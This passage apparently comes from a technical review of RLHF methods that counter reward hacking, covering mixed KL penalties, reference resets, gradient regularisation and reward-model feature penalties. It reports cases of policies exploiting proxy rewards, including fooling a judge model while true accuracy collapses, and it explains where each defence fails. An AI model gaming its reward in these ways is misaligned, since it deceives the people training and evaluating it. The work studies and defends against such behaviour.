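He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF holds the policy too tightly. The KL penalty keeps it near the starting model while clipping limits each step from the latest policy $\pi_t$, and the region that satisfies both shrinks as training proceeds. They replace the two restraints with one penalty:

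$$\beta\big[w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big].$$

This is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two models, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,w}\,\pi_t^{\,1-w}$. Solving each update exactly gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{w}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-w}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Repeating this update leads to the ordinary KL solution with coefficient $w\beta$, and the pull towards the latest policy only slows convergence. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, the first update in the worked example is as safe as an ordinary KL penalty of 1. After eleven exact updates, hacks are more common than good responses, and the policy eventually writes hacks 99.8% of the time. The match with the ordinary KL solution is less exact in He and colleagues' own runs, which rescale the rewards in every batch.

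Their algorithm, DAR, fine-tunes the model on its own samples, giving more weight to those with a high reward or a relatively high probability under the starting model. They trained Qwen2-7B online on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, using a larger Qwen model's judgements as the reward and GPT-4-Turbo as a separate judge. DAR's answers beat the starting model's 92.4% of the time on average, against 85.2% for GRPO. DAR's lead was smaller in a second test, which used a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it beat the starting model 54.2% of the time after adjusting for length, against 52.3% for RLOO.

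These comparisons show that answers improved, but they don't show that hacking decreased. The most relevant evidence comes from an ablation at $\beta = 0.05$. Lowering $w$ improved the results until $w$ reached zero, which left only the pull towards the latest policy. The responses then became needlessly long and 8% never ended properly, which He and colleagues classify as reward hacking. A small pull towards the starting model seems worth keeping.

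### Moving the reference

The reference resets described earlier go further by replacing the starting model with the latest policy as the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why this can speed up learning. They prove that REINFORCE, even with a KL penalty towards a fixed starting model, can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising.

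This happens because a policy gradient changes common responses faster than rare ones. Suppose the best response earns 1 point and has a probability of 20%, a slightly worse one earns 0.9 and has 60%, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.74. In the simplest policy, each response's score changes by its probability times its advantage, which is 0.052 for the best response and 0.096 for the runner-up. The runner-up's lead therefore grows at first, and in unfavourable cases the best response becomes so rare that learning stalls. A fixed KL penalty cannot reliably prevent this, because it has to be weak for the policy to approach the maximum reward. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round and still let the policy move far from where it started over many rounds.

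The theory assumes the reward is correct, and with a faulty reward model, faster learning could reach a hack sooner. Yet resets raised the true reward in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper attributes this to resets leading training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely alter the proxy reward. Sharp peaks in the proxy reward are suspicious because, if true quality changes smoothly and two nearly identical answers receive very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong.

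The paper also penalises sharpness directly by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters. This needs no reference policy. In one test, a small Qwen model learned school mathematics from a larger Qwen model's verdicts. Without the penalty, the gradient grew just as the policy began to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving. The method also beat a KL penalty on GPT-judged win rate in RLHF.

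Of the reference-free methods, this one has the most direct evidence that it counters reward hacking. But the theory behind it assumes continuous actions. It also does not cover reward errors without a sharp peak to avoid, such as a reward model steadily adding points for every extra sentence.

### Schedules for the two coefficients

Another option is to change a coefficient during training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma model to write database queries with a KL coefficient of 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for 40 more, and then zero. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 in a run with no KL penalty, and accuracy was 2.09% higher. The experiment did not measure hacking. With a learned reward model, this schedule would remove the penalty just as the policy reached unfamiliar text, so preventing hacking might require raising the coefficient over time instead.

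*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) instead adjusts the entropy coefficient to hold entropy near a target, accounting for the difficulty of each question. It measures how often one or several attempts succeed, so it too tests exploration. Çağatan and Akgün suggest entropy scheduling and margin-based constraints as possible fixes for their online method, but they tested neither. An entropy target could stop the rise in entropy that accompanied their failed runs, but it could not stop a hack that has the same entropy as a good summary.

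### Anchoring to what the reward model knows

Dai and colleagues found that the proxy reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, so they anchor the policy to that data instead of to the starting model. Their algorithm, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, regularises the estimates of future reward to reduce the policy's incentive to choose tokens that the data do not support. In theory, the policy improves steadily until it is the best one within the supported region. They measure hacking directly in experiments with a gold reward model. Errors in the proxy on ordinary, well-supported text would still misdirect the policy's training.

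*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distance inside the reward model. Let $h(y)$ be the list of features from which the reward model computes its score, and let $v$ and $\Sigma$ be the average and covariance of those features over the supervised model's responses. The penalised reward is

$$r(y) - \eta\sqrt{(h(y)-v)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(y)-v)}.$$

Dividing by the covariance penalises shifts more in directions where normal responses barely vary. If one feature usually varies by 1 unit and another by 0.1, a change of 0.5 is half the usual variation in the first but five times the usual variation in the second. The formula has the same logic as the robustness theorems. If the final score is a weighted sum of the features with uncertain weights, the penalty represents the worst score consistent with that uncertainty.

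This method aims to reduce reward hacking and, like EPPO, lets the policy change its wording as long as an internal measurement stays normal. Its weakness is that the measurement comes from the reward model, so a hack that produces the same features as a good answer gets the same penalty.
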